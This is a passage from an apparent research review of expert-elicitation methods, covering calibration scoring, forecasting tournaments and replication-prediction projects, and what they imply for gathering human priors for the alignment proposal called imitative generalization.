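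Published monetary costs are rarer, partly because experts often volunteer. The students in the clinic simulation each gave eight distributions in about two hours and earned an average of £30.60, or a little under £4 per distribution. Participants in the experiments by Mandel and colleagues received at most $5 for 18 four-part questions and some other tasks, or less than 28 cents per question. These figures exclude researchers' time, and neither group consisted of experts.

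At these rates, imitative generalization could not use a full protocol for most judgements. Eliciting priors on 1,000 statements from one background model would take about 13,000 expert-hours at the SHELF workshop's rate, or more than six working years. At the asthma rate it would take less than 180 hours, but the search has to compare many background models, and nobody has prepared their statements as questions.

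The European Food Safety Authority has a method that saves expert time by fully eliciting only the quantities that matter most. The team running the exercise first gives every quantity a rough best estimate and range, then varies one quantity at a time to see how much the final result changes. A search for Z* could similarly reserve careful judgements for the statements that decide between the leading candidates. However, a rough range may be too narrow precisely where people are overconfident, which would make an important quantity look unimportant.

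O'Hagan suggests another compromise, in which experts go through a full workshop for a few quantities and then answer a questionnaire about the rest. A few days after the 2014 workshop, the experts received a questionnaire about how their answers would change under different scenarios. Experts can then use their training to answer many more questions, and in imitative generalization the same people could go on to judge thousands of items.

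### Beliefs about several quantities at once

So far each quantity has been treated separately, but the statements in a background model depend on one another. Two quantities are independent for an expert if learning one would not change their beliefs about the other. O'Hagan's example is the date of the next British general election and the date of the next lunar eclipse visible from a particular house. The most direct way to capture dependence is to ask conditional questions. An expert gives a distribution for X, then a median for Y, and then says what that median would be if X turned out to be low, middling or high. People find this considerably harder than thinking about one quantity. O'Hagan writes that there is essentially no research on which questions about two quantities experts understand best, or what new biases such questions create.

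A shortcut is to ask for the probability that two quantities will both be above their medians or both below. Software converts the answer into a correlation and fits a standard joint distribution called a Gaussian copula. An answer of 0.5 means no correlation, and 0.75 means a correlation of about 0.71.

With three quantities, the answers may contradict each other. Suppose an expert says that A and B will fall on the same side with probability 0.9, B and C with probability 0.9, and A and C with probability 0.7. A and C can be on opposite sides only if A and B are, or B and C are. The chance of that is at most 0.2, so the last answer should be at least 0.8. Few people would notice the contradiction unaided, so a facilitator has to help the expert repair it. O'Hagan considers such fits unreliable for more than four or five dependent quantities, far fewer than a background model would contain.

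Practitioners often avoid dependence instead by choosing different quantities to elicit, which is called elaboration. The 2014 workshop's target was the number of long-term conditions among people over 85 in 2035. This equals the 2012 rate, adjusted for the percentage change, times the future population. The experts treated these three parts as independent and only had to judge the change, because good data existed for the other two. Neighboring age groups would have been strongly dependent, so the experts judged three that were far apart and the analysts interpolated between them.

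Elaboration does in practice what Irving hoped a protocol could do for background models. It works because someone who understands the subject looks for the right way to split the problem, and no protocol has a mechanical procedure for finding that split.

In a SHELF workshop, the experts can judge whether the impartial observer would consider two quantities independent. When a formula pools the experts' answers instead, no person holds the resulting beliefs, so the facilitator or client has to decide whether to assume independence.

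### Asking about outcomes and computing the prior

Experts often know more about what they will observe than about the hidden quantities in a model. A doctor may have no intuition for the parameters of a probability distribution but a good idea of how many of the next 20 patients will recover. Predictive elicitation infers a prior from such predictions.

In Bockting and Bürkner (2025), in *elicito*, a software package for this purpose, an analyst first writes down a model that can simulate observations, and decides which features of those observations to ask about. The expert answers. The software then

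1. starts with a trial prior
2. draws hidden quantities from it and simulates observations
3. measures how far the simulated features are from the expert's answers
4. adjusts the prior to reduce the difference, and repeats.

The adjustment uses the same kind of calculation that trains neural networks. The prior can be a standard curve or, if none is suitable, a neural network.

The main difficulty is that many priors can fit the same answers. Suppose the doctor says only that they expect 10 of the 20 patients to recover. They could be almost certain that the recovery rate is near 50%, or consider every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Asking for quartiles distinguishes these beliefs, since the first gives quartiles of about 8 and 12 patients and the second gives 5 and 15. But a model with dozens of hidden quantities would need many more such questions. Bockting and Bürkner note that questions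 about outcomes are easy to understand but the answers often give little information about individual parameters, while questions about parameters are informative but hard to answer.

They recommend running the software several times from different starting points and showing the resulting priors to the expert. If some look implausible, the expert's answers have not narrowed down the prior enough, and the analyst should ask for more.

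This approach suits the part of imitative generalization that deals with numerical estimates, because people could make predictions about familiar things instead of judging an abstract background model. But the analyst must first specify a model that can simulate the data, whereas imitative generalization is supposed to search over many kinds of background model. Also, when people's answers fit more than one prior, something else has to determine which is used. If the prior is a neural network, this is partly determined by the network's own inductive bias, which learning the prior from people was meant to replace.

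### Minutes per judgement and no facilitator

Most protocols assume that somebody is there to notice when an expert has misunderstood. In the European Food Safety Authority's first attempt at the modified Delphi method, experts received detailed instructions by email, but their answers showed that they had not read or not understood them. This led to an online training course. Three of the four doctors in the asthma trial would have been happy to repeat the exercise without a facilitator, while the fourth said the task would have been unclear without one.

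The features that could survive in a short, unsupervised task are these:

- Online training and practice questions with known answers, which people complete once before a long series of judgements.
- Exact definitions. In a large search nobody could check every question, but people could test the templates that generate them.
- Separate questions for the lowest and highest values, followed by a confidence level that the person chooses. Software can rescale the ranges.
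- Private answers, given before people see anyone else's. Keeping out suggested numbers is only partly possible, because a background model contains numbers of its own.
- Seed questions mixed in with the real ones.
- A formula for combining answers.
- A second private answer after reading other people's reasons, for judgements important enough to justify roughly twice the time.

Live discussion, agreement on an impartial observer's view, spoken challenges and an expert's approval of the fitted curve would all have to be dropped. The judges could no longer do the elaboration themselves, so the task's designer would have to find the independent parts beforehand.

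## Checks of experts' probabilities against known answers

Seed questions are one of the few parts of an elicitation protocol that could be kept in a short, unsupervised task, and the only part that measures how good people's probabilities are. Roger Cooke's classical model depends on them more than any other protocol does. Its users have published hundreds of experts' answers alongside the true values, which shows how well specialists judge uncertainty in their own fields.

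### Scoring in the classical model

Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every quantity, both those the analyst needs and those in the seed questions. The percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. In effect, the expert has given these intervals, from lowest to highest, a 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% chance of containing the true value.

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain the logic with a simplified case that counts only misses. An expert who gives 90% ranges for ten quantities should expect about one miss, a true value that falls outside its range. If the stated 90% is correct, the probability of three or more misses is 0.07, of four or more 0.01, and of five or more 0.002. These figures are P-values, the probabilities of results at least this bad if the expert's stated probabilities are correct.

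The full score uses all four intervals. With N seed questions, the analyst finds the share s of true values in each interval, compares it with the expected share p, and computes

2N × (sum over the four intervals of s log(s/p)).

The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom would be at least this large. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Using four intervals also helps detect people whose medians are consistently too high or too low. Someone who misses only one value in ten, but whose median is too high every time, scores about 0.003.

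An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so a second score, information, measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat one. According to Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, an expert must make their ranges roughly half as wide to double this score. Multiplying the two scores gives the expert's weight in a linear pool. Information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of three within a panel, while statistical accuracy scores differ by orders of magnitude, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy. Experts below a cutoff for accuracy get no weight. Analysts usually choose the cutoff that gives the pool its best score on the seed questions, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

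Colson and Cooke describe a study of the damage invasive species do in the Great Lakes. Nine specialists answered 13 seed questions, and their statistical accuracy ranged from 0.45 down to about two in a billion. Only two received any weight in the performance-weighted pool. One had an accuracy of 0.45 and an information score of about 0.27, and the other had 0.10 and 0.70. Their weights, 65% and 35%, were proportional to the products of these scores, 0.124 and 0.068. The weighted pool had an accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for a pool that weighted all nine equally. The two pools had similar median estimates, but the equal-weight pool's 90% ranges were on average a third wider.

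### How experts scored

Colson and Cooke analysed 33 studies from between 2006 and March 2015, with 322 experts. Each study had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions, most often ten. Only 87 experts, or 27%, had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. More than half of the 322 scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In about one study in five, no expert scored above 0.05.

Reputation is a poor guide to which experts judge probabilities well. Experts' rankings of each other correlate with experience and publications but not with performance on questions with known answers.

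The pools did far better than the individual experts. The equal-weight pool scored above 0.05 in 55 of the 58 studies that Cooke lists. Averaging narrow distributions that disagree produces a wide one, which corrects much of the overconfidence without scoring the experts. Performance-weighted pools also scored above 0.05 in 55 studies, but they usually scored higher than equal-weight pools and were much more informative.

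| Performance weights beat equal weights on | 33 studies, 2006–2015 | Later update |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | 26 | 45 of 58 |
| Information | 32 | 56 of 58 |
| The two combined | 31 | 53 of 58 |
| The two combined, on held-back questions | 26 | 42 of 49 |

The first three rows overstate how well performance weights do, because the same seed questions set the weights and test them. A proper test would use the quantities that the study was about, but analysts ask experts about those because nobody has the data, and none of the 33 studies had true values for them. Researchers therefore set the weights with some of the seed questions and test the pool on the rest. The last row shows the results.

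*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports the larger held-back test, which covers 49 studies, 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Pools with performance weights beat pools with equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two kinds of pool were equally good, 42 or more wins would occur about once in five million times. But the advantage came entirely from narrower distributions. On the held-back questions, the average statistical accuracy was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5.

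They also tested whether luck alone could explain the differences between experts. They randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its members a thousand times per study, which removes any lasting difference between people. If luck explained everything, a panel's average accuracy would exceed that of 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck may be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. Some people are better at this than others, although *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) found in 6,761 forecasts that results varied more between questions than between experts.

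### How little ten questions reveal

Experts' scores can show that they differ without showing which one to trust. Cooke writes that ten seed questions can identify only gross differences, since even for a well-calibrated expert an analyst would expect just half a true value in each of the outer intervals. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 15% chance of missing at most one value in ten, and so of looking well calibrated. In a panel of ten such experts with independent errors, there is an 80% chance that at least one looks that good. The real figure is probably lower, because experts who answer the same questions tend to miss the same ones. Still, choosing the expert with the best score is subject to the optimizer's curse, just as choosing among background models is.

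The score can be misleading at this sample size. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, compare two imaginary experts who give identical ranges for ten questions. The one who gives four medians that exactly equal the true values scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because the rules count an exact hit as falling in the interval below the median. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions and advise against reading much into differences between experts who both score above 0.05.

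Cooke and colleagues took a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, and recalculated the experts' weights for all 560 ways of leaving out three questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of those eight received no weight in some recalculations and all of it in others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests support the weighting method but not any particular set of weights.

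Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, tested performance weights on 58 people who had worked in eight groups to forecast 13 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef. The highest individual score was 0.53 out of a possible 0.93, and a single extra miss accounted for the difference. In the median group, most versions of performance weighting left accuracy unchanged at 0.36, and the optimized versions made the pooled forecast more informative. The study found no guarantee in advance that weighting would help.

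Critics have long doubted that so few questions can measure expertise. Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, objected that one such evaluation, by Bolger and Rowe, ignored the extensive performance data already in public. Bolger and Rowe (2015) replied in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that those data were of the wrong kind, and that only experimental evidence would settle how useful unequal weights are. The shuffling test has since answered part of the criticism, but not the part about picking the right person from a particular panel. Practitioners are divided too. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, a review of health economics, found that in most of the applications it covered, analysts saw too little justification for unequal weights.

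### Averaging numbers and averaging distributions

The same data show that how analysts combine experts' answers can matter more than which experts' answers they use. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either range and overlaps neither. Averaging the distributions gives a spread from 0 to 11. Averaging percentiles produced a statistical accuracy below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies, while averaging distributions with equal weights never produced one below 0.04.

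A project could make this mistake without noticing if it trained a surrogate to predict people's stated percentiles by minimizing squared error. The surrogate would learn the average percentile and be badly overconfident, even if each person were well calibrated. A surrogate trained to predict the probabilities people give to fixed intervals avoids this problem because it learns the average distribution, but partition dependence then affects the answers.

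Averaging experts' best guesses is usually less accurate than pooling their probability distributions and taking the median. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their pooled distribution was close to 200. Across 49 studies, the average of experts' medians was typically 1.46 times as far from the truth as the median of a pool that weighted experts equally, and 1.65 times as far as the median of a pool that weighted them by performance.

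Extreme errors cause much of the inaccuracy in experts' estimates. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts and found that averaging their medians was barely better than picking one expert at random. A few estimates were wrong by so many orders of magnitude that the average error kept growing as more forecasts were added. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* examined 73 data sets containing over 169,000 estimates and also found far more extreme errors than a bell curve would produce. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) reports that adding experts makes averaged point forecasts worse, but improves a panel's statistical accuracy when the experts give probabilities.

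A handful of people is enough when wild errors are rare. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2026), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, found that five to ten forecasters provide most of the gains from averaging forecasts of growth and inflation. Economists seldom disagree about inflation by a factor of a thousand, but people judging the probability of a long background model easily could, so their judgements probably resemble Cooke's data more than the economists' forecasts.

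Agreement among experts also does not show that a panel is right. In Cooke's data, experts whose ranges included and missed the same true values as their colleagues' ranges were more accurate in well-calibrated panels and less accurate in badly calibrated ones.

### The Good Judgment Project

Forecasting tournaments involve far more people than Cooke's small panels, and participants forecast events instead of estimating quantities, which is closer to judging whether a statement is true. In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year tournament in which university teams forecast world politics. A typical question was whether a certain leader would leave office before a certain date. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

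Thousands of volunteers gave the project probabilities for about 500 questions over the four years, and could revise them until each question closed. The project graded these forecasts with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams, so it could measure the effects of training and teamwork.

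Training took about an hour and included starting from base rates and averaging several estimates. Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) puts the gain from working in teams at 23% in the first year.

After each year, the project moved the best 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own. About 70% of them were still in the top 2% a year later, more than luck could produce. It is harder to say how much of this was talent, because working with other superforecasters may also have helped them.

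The last gain came from aggregation. The project's formulas gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then pushed the average away from 50%. One way to do this is to replace a probability p with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a).

With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. The adjustment accounts for the different evidence that people in a crowd hold. If several of them each reached 70% on separate grounds, someone who knew everything they knew would be surer than any of them. Using all these methods, the project beat the agency's control group by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

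An hour's training is practical for any project, and it does not replace anyone's beliefs with someone else's. But the last adjustment improves accuracy by producing a number that perhaps nobody in the crowd believes, so a system that learned from it would no longer be learning a human prior in the ordinary sense.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Questions about AI are a harder test because conditions change quickly, and imitative generalization is meant for changed conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, held its tournament on threats to humanity in 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Its report scoring the short-term questions, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), found the superforecasters and the experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups expected much less progress in AI than occurred.

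| Outcome by 2025 | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across the four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the AI experts gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters had the best records on world politics, but they were further off than the AI experts on every question. A single mistake about the speed of AI progress would explain all four errors, so they don't count as separate failures, and a low probability for one surprising outcome doesn't prove bad calibration.

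The institute also published a study of AI and biological risk in 2025. Most of its experts thought AI would not match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but testing then showed that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The median expert had put the yearly risk of a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level. The experts' conditional judgement therefore implied a risk five times their original estimate, because they had given a low probability to something that was already true. In imitative generalization, the conditional judgement and the probability of the condition are separate inputs, and this study suggests that experts can get the second badly wrong even if the first is right.

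AI researchers' estimates of more distant milestones have also been unstable. Their estimate for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Neither estimate can be checked yet, but at most one of them can be close to right.

### Claims without an answer key

Seed questions can encourage honesty as well as measure accuracy. Suppose people earn 1 − (1 − p)² points if an event happens and 1 − p² if it does not, where p is the probability they state. Someone who believes 60% expects 0.76 points for saying so and 0.67 for saying 90%. Scoring rules like this, which give the highest expected score only for stating one's actual belief, are "strictly proper". The classical model's weights also have this property when there are many seed questions.

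Nane and Cooke stress that rewarding honesty differs from rewarding quality. In Cooke's example, someone gives a 50% chance of heads for each of 100 coin tosses. Under a scoring rule that rewards honesty, that person gets the same total score whether 50 or all 100 tosses land heads, though the forecasts were plainly bad in the second case. For imitative generalization, honesty matters more than quality.

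Both uses require a known answer. Analysts can often check a background model's estimates against one, such as its estimate of how many patients a hospital will admit next month, but its explanations are harder to check. No report published next year will show whether a theory of inflation was correct, and two theories that fit all the data will imply the same answers to most of the questions an analyst could score.

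An experiment can sometimes provide part of an answer key. Otis's *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds* compared forecasts from 863 academic experts with the results of seven large randomized experiments on policies such as psychotherapy and skills training. Only 65% of individual experts correctly identified which of two policies would work better, where guessing would give 50%. This task is close to the comparisons Barnes would ask for, and it concerns causes rather than just quantities. But it tests explanations only through their consequences, and experiments on this scale are expensive.

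An expert's skill on questions with known answers may not extend to questions without them. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that someone who does well on one kind of task will do well on another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at judging single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. A background model needs both kinds of judgment. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions showed no clear relationship with their estimates of long-term risk, so the accuracy scores did not help in deciding which of two very different views of the future to believe.

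Small probabilities are almost impossible to check. Even if people are right to give claims a probability of 1 in 10,000, an analyst needs 30,000 such claims with known answers to expect three to be true. The classical model has a version for probabilities of events, but it requires many more seed questions than the version for quantities, and hardly anyone has used it.

Good seed questions are also in limited supply. Experts do no better than other people on general-knowledge questions, which would be easy to find, and their answers to them do not predict how they perform in their own field. Good seed questions usually come from unpublished data or reports about to appear, and finding them takes someone who knows the subject. Working remotely may also reduce accuracy. Colson and Cooke note that experts in a large set of remote panels for the World Health Organization did worse than those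 in the 33 studies, nearly all done in person, but they cannot say whether distance was the cause.

In imitative generalization, conditional judgements can be checked against D, where every item has a known answer. A project could score each labeller on thousands of questions instead of ten, which would remove most of the luck from the scores. But labellers are supposed to take the background model as true. If it is false, a labeller who quietly ignores it and answers from their own knowledge will be more accurate than one who follows the instructions. Weighting labellers by accuracy would then favour those not doing the task, and bad background models would score too well. Comparing labellers only under background models that fit D well would reduce this problem, but the search spends most of its time on models that fit D poorly.

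### Whose prior the system would learn

Performance weights can move the result far from what the group believes. *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients* asked nine participants for the risk that various elderly patients would die within 30 days. Performance on 14 seed questions gave two surgical residents 93% of the weight. The pooled risks ranged from 21% to 63% with equal weights and from 12% to 51% with performance weights, which gave a lower risk for every patient. The residents may have been right, but it would be wrong to describe the performance-weighted risks as the participants' view.

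There is a good case for using careful forecasters' priors in imitative generalization. The safety argument requires a human prior, and a careful forecaster's prior is as human as anyone else's. Most experts' stated distributions are far too narrow, so the average person's prior contains errors they would not defend after seeing their results. Many people would defer to someone with a better record, so a system that learned from that person would indirectly follow the wishes of those who deferred. This approach would also need fewer judges, who could spend longer on each judgement.

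The first argument against choosing judges by their record comes from forecasts about AI. Superforecasters earned their status on political questions that were answered within months, where expecting little change is usually right. When AI progressed quickly, the same habit may have made their forecasts less accurate. A project that chose its judges by their record would risk copying habits that suit the seed questions and then relying on those habits under different conditions.

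This is the problem imitative generalization was meant to solve. Two experts, like the two policies in Christiano's argument, can do equally well on the questions people can check and disagree about everything else. The danger is smaller with people, who share more background assumptions with one another than with a neural network. But it grows as the panel shrinks, because the peculiarities of one or two judges don't average out.

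If the system is to act for many people, they may reasonably object to a prior that comes from a few good forecasters, especially on matters where nobody can show that the forecasters are right. Weighting experts equally is easier to defend to them and gives well-calibrated, if rather vague, distributions.

Accuracy seems a reasonable basis for training people and for discarding clearly careless answers, but a weak one for choosing among sincere priors. Discarding answers still needs care, because even a seemingly lenient cutoff, a statistical accuracy of 0.05, would have excluded almost three-quarters of the experts in the 33 studies. A project could instead run the search for Z* twice, once with equal weights and once with performance weights. If both runs produce the same background model, the dispute over whose prior to use doesn't affect the result. If they produce different models that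 fit D equally well, the seed questions can't be used to determine which is right.

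## Programmes that collected thousands of judgements

A panel of ten experts with ten seed questions is far too small for imitative generalization. One of the largest attempts to run a structured protocol on thousands of questions is repliCATS, a project led from the University of Melbourne. It asked people how likely published social science findings were to replicate, meaning that a new study of the same question would find the same pattern. The project was part of SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded to develop automated ratings of research. The human judgements served as a benchmark for the automated ratings.

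Participants who judge whether a finding will replicate give a probability for a statement in prose, as they would in a plausibility judgement, and a new study can eventually show whether the finding replicates. The task is not quite the same, because they also see the evidence for the finding.

### How repliCATS reached 3,432 claims

In SCORE, a claim was one finding backed by one statistical test, such as that people solve moderately difficult logic puzzles more accurately when the font is hard to read. Participants saw the claim, its main statistics and the full paper. They then completed IDEA's two private rounds online and could add written reasons for their probabilities. Separate questions covered matters such as the paper's clarity and the finding's plausibility, so that people would not use the probability to express those opinions.

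*Eliciting group judgements about replicability* (Pearson, Fraser and colleagues) reports that 637 participants made more than 17,000 judgements on 3,432 claims in 15 months, or about five judgements per claim and 27 per person. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) counts only the 3,000 claims in SCORE's first phase, which 550 people assessed over 18 months. The count of 3,432 probably includes claims assessed in experiments and teaching on the same website.

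Workshop groups took just under 30 minutes per claim on average and spent about a third of that time gathering information. A group of four or five therefore spent 2 to 2.5 person-hours on each claim, or assessed 0.4 to 0.5 claims per person-hour. This is roughly two to five times as fast as IDEA at its recommended daily limit.

Most participants were volunteers who received little or no money. The project recruited them at conferences and online, and tried to keep them interested with badges, a running count of claims and a community page. The badges rewarded useful habits, such as regularly giving reasons and responding to those of others. Undergraduates at the University of North Carolina could assess claims for extra credit.

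Participants assessed about a third of the claims at three workshops held alongside conferences, where each group had a facilitator. To get through the rest in time, the project needed a remote version, which dropped several parts of IDEA. Remote participants picked their own claims, worked at different times and had no facilitator. Those who chose the same claim formed a group, so people with similar expertise probably ended up together, although IDEA calls for varied groups.

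The website also encouraged people to complete both rounds in one sitting. The first person to judge a claim therefore saw nobody else's answer before giving a second estimate, and the next person saw only one other answer. To compensate, the website kept each claim open for 72 hours after the last judgement and emailed the group to invite revisions. After 150 remote claims, the project cut the group size from five to four on what Pearson and colleagues call "purely pragmatic grounds". They had no accuracy data yet, so they checked the change by looking at how much people revised their answers between rounds.

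The project couldn't recruit enough people to give each claim to more than one group, so for most claims nobody knows whether a second group would have given a similar probability.

### From 84% to 68%

In 2019, the team tested the method on 25 claims that other projects had already tried to replicate. Five groups of five people assessed every claim. When the researchers pooled all 25 people's judgements, the resulting probability was on the correct side of 50% for 84% of the claims. The AUC ("area under the curve") was 0.94, which means a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a 94% chance of receiving a higher probability than a randomly chosen claim that did not.

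Forecasts scored lower on SCORE's own claims. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* checks the forecasts against 37 new replications. It also covers Replication Markets, a separate project in which participants answered surveys and traded contracts whose value depended on whether a claim replicated. The market price served as the group's probability that the claim would replicate. Both projects had a median AUC of 0.76.

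| Forecasts | Replications | Correct side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| repliCATS, early test | 25 | 84% |
| repliCATS, SCORE claims | 37 | 68% (range 59–78%) |
| Replication Markets, SCORE claims | 37 | 73% (range 68–76%) |

The ranges probably reflect different ways of pooling the same answers, since repliCATS alone tried 38 formulas. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports best results of 76% for repliCATS and 78% for the markets, but the preprint has the two figures swapped.

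Several things could explain the fall from 84%. The outcomes of the 25 early replications were already public, and Fraser and colleagues expected that some participants knew them. Most participants were also psychologists judging psychology papers, whereas SCORE's claims ranged from criminology to finance. The early test pooled 25 people per claim, while the main programme usually had four or five. Chance could account for much of the rest, because both samples were small (21 of 25 claims judged correctly in the early test, and about 25 of 37 in the later one). If the true accuracy were the same in both tests, a gap at least this large would arise roughly one time in seven.

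Nobody has measured how much running the protocol remotely reduced its accuracy. But 68% is the better guide to what repliCATS achieves at scale, because prior knowledge of the outcomes would raise the early score regardless of the protocol's quality.

Even forecasters who are right about every underlying effect might not score 100%, because whether a claim counts as replicated can depend on how success is defined. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports SCORE's replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. By the usual test, which requires a statistically significant result with the original pattern, 49% of the papers replicated. Across 13 definitions of success, the figure ranged from 29% to 75%.

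A further test used 100 claims from early research on COVID-19, a subject on which hardly anyone had experience. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) compares 98 people experienced in evaluating research with 88 beginners, all undergraduates, with both groups using the repliCATS method. On the 29 claims with adequate replications, the experienced participants' estimates fell on the correct side of 50% for 61% of claims, and the beginners' for 69%. Someone who predicted success every time would have scored 66%, because 19 of the 29 claims replicated.

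On the same 29 claims, market prices scored 69%, the average survey answer scored 72%, and a forecast based on P-values scored 76%. With so few claims, these differences mean little, but they don't suggest that structured discussion beat simpler methods. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) also found only suggestive evidence. Market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes, and average survey answers had a correlation of 0.26.

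If a claim starts at even odds, a verdict that is right 68% of the time moves the odds to about 2 to 1, which is 0.75 nats of evidence. The single picture of a husky on grass provided 4.6 nats. Half an hour of discussion among four or five people therefore provides weak evidence about whether a claim is true. It may provide better evidence of what the people believe, which matters more for imitative generalization, but SCORE had no way to measure that.

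### Machines that learned from the judgements

SCORE is also an early trial of the plan to collect some human judgements and have machines supply the rest. Three teams built systems to predict the experts' assessments, with methods ranging from simulated markets of trading programs to analysis of a paper's arguments. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that the systems matched the distribution of human judgements modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from those that did not.

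That failure also suggests that the systems did not copy the human forecasts closely, since those forecasts did separate the two kinds of claim to some extent. The systems seem to have learned roughly how often people give high or low probabilities, but not which claims should get them. This inference is tentative because there are so few replications to check against.

Later systems did better for a while. In 2025, the Center for Open Science launched a public competition to predict replication outcomes automatically, and graded the entries by Brier score. In the first round, on 132 claims, none of the ten teams beat 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. The Center then released those outcomes for training, and found that in the next round the best model from each of the 15 teams beat 0.25 on 130 new claims. Median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%, according to *Predicting Replicability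 Challenge*, a preprint on the two rounds.

The last round took its claims from a different project, on health behaviour. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25 on the 41 claims. The models could still rank claims. Of those they rated highest, 61% replicated, compared with 29% of those they rated lowest. But their probabilities were less well calibrated, especially the high ones. One likely reason is that only 46% of claims replicated in this round, compared with 52% and 55% in the earlier rounds, though this explanation is tentative because the sample is so small.

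People may still improve such systems. In Chakravorti (2026), *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, markets that mixed people with trading programs matched or outperformed those with only programs, with a few exceptions.

### Whether there is one prior to collect

Giving each claim to one small group assumes that another group would give similar answers. The COVID-19 study provides a rare check, because beginners and experienced participants judged the same 100 claims. Their probabilities had a correlation of 0.48, so the two groups agreed only partly.

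Everyday beliefs should be an easier case. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, studied 4,407 statements from sources that included proverbs, news articles, campaign emails and collections of common-sense knowledge for AI. They recruited 2,046 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person rated 50 random statements, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

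Each statement in the study gets two scores, consensus and awareness. Consensus is 2 × |p − 1/2|, where p is the share of people who agree, so it is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's answer. The statement's "commonsensicality" is the square root of their product. For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that "experience is imperative to run a country", which gives a consensus of 0.73. With an awareness of 0.95, the statement's commonsensicality is 0.83. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up".

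Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) later analysed the same data in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* and found that factual statements scored 9 points higher than opinions on a 100-point scale. People also agreed more about the physical world than about society, and more about literal statements than about figures of speech. Age, education and political leaning had little influence on how well a person's answers matched other people's, but people who were better at reading others' thoughts gave answers that matched better.

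Whiting and Watts also measured how many people share a whole set of beliefs. They looked for the largest group of people who gave identical answers, both about their own view and about other people's, on a given fraction of the statements. The 102,300 ratings covered only about 1% of the nine million possible person-statement pairs, so they trained a model to fill in the rest and applied the measure to 50 statements. Liu (2024), in the slides *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, reports that about 8% of people shared a quarter of the statements and almost nobody shared half. These figures are probably too high, because the model tended to exaggerate agreement.

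The measure is very strict, so this result doesn't prove that every person has a different prior. If 90% of people gave the majority answer about each of 25 statements, and the exceptions were independent, only about 7% would give the majority answer on all 25. Yes-or-no questions can also exaggerate disagreement, since people who think a statement is 45% and 55% likely give opposite answers, and they can hide disagreement between people at 55% and 99%, who both answer yes.

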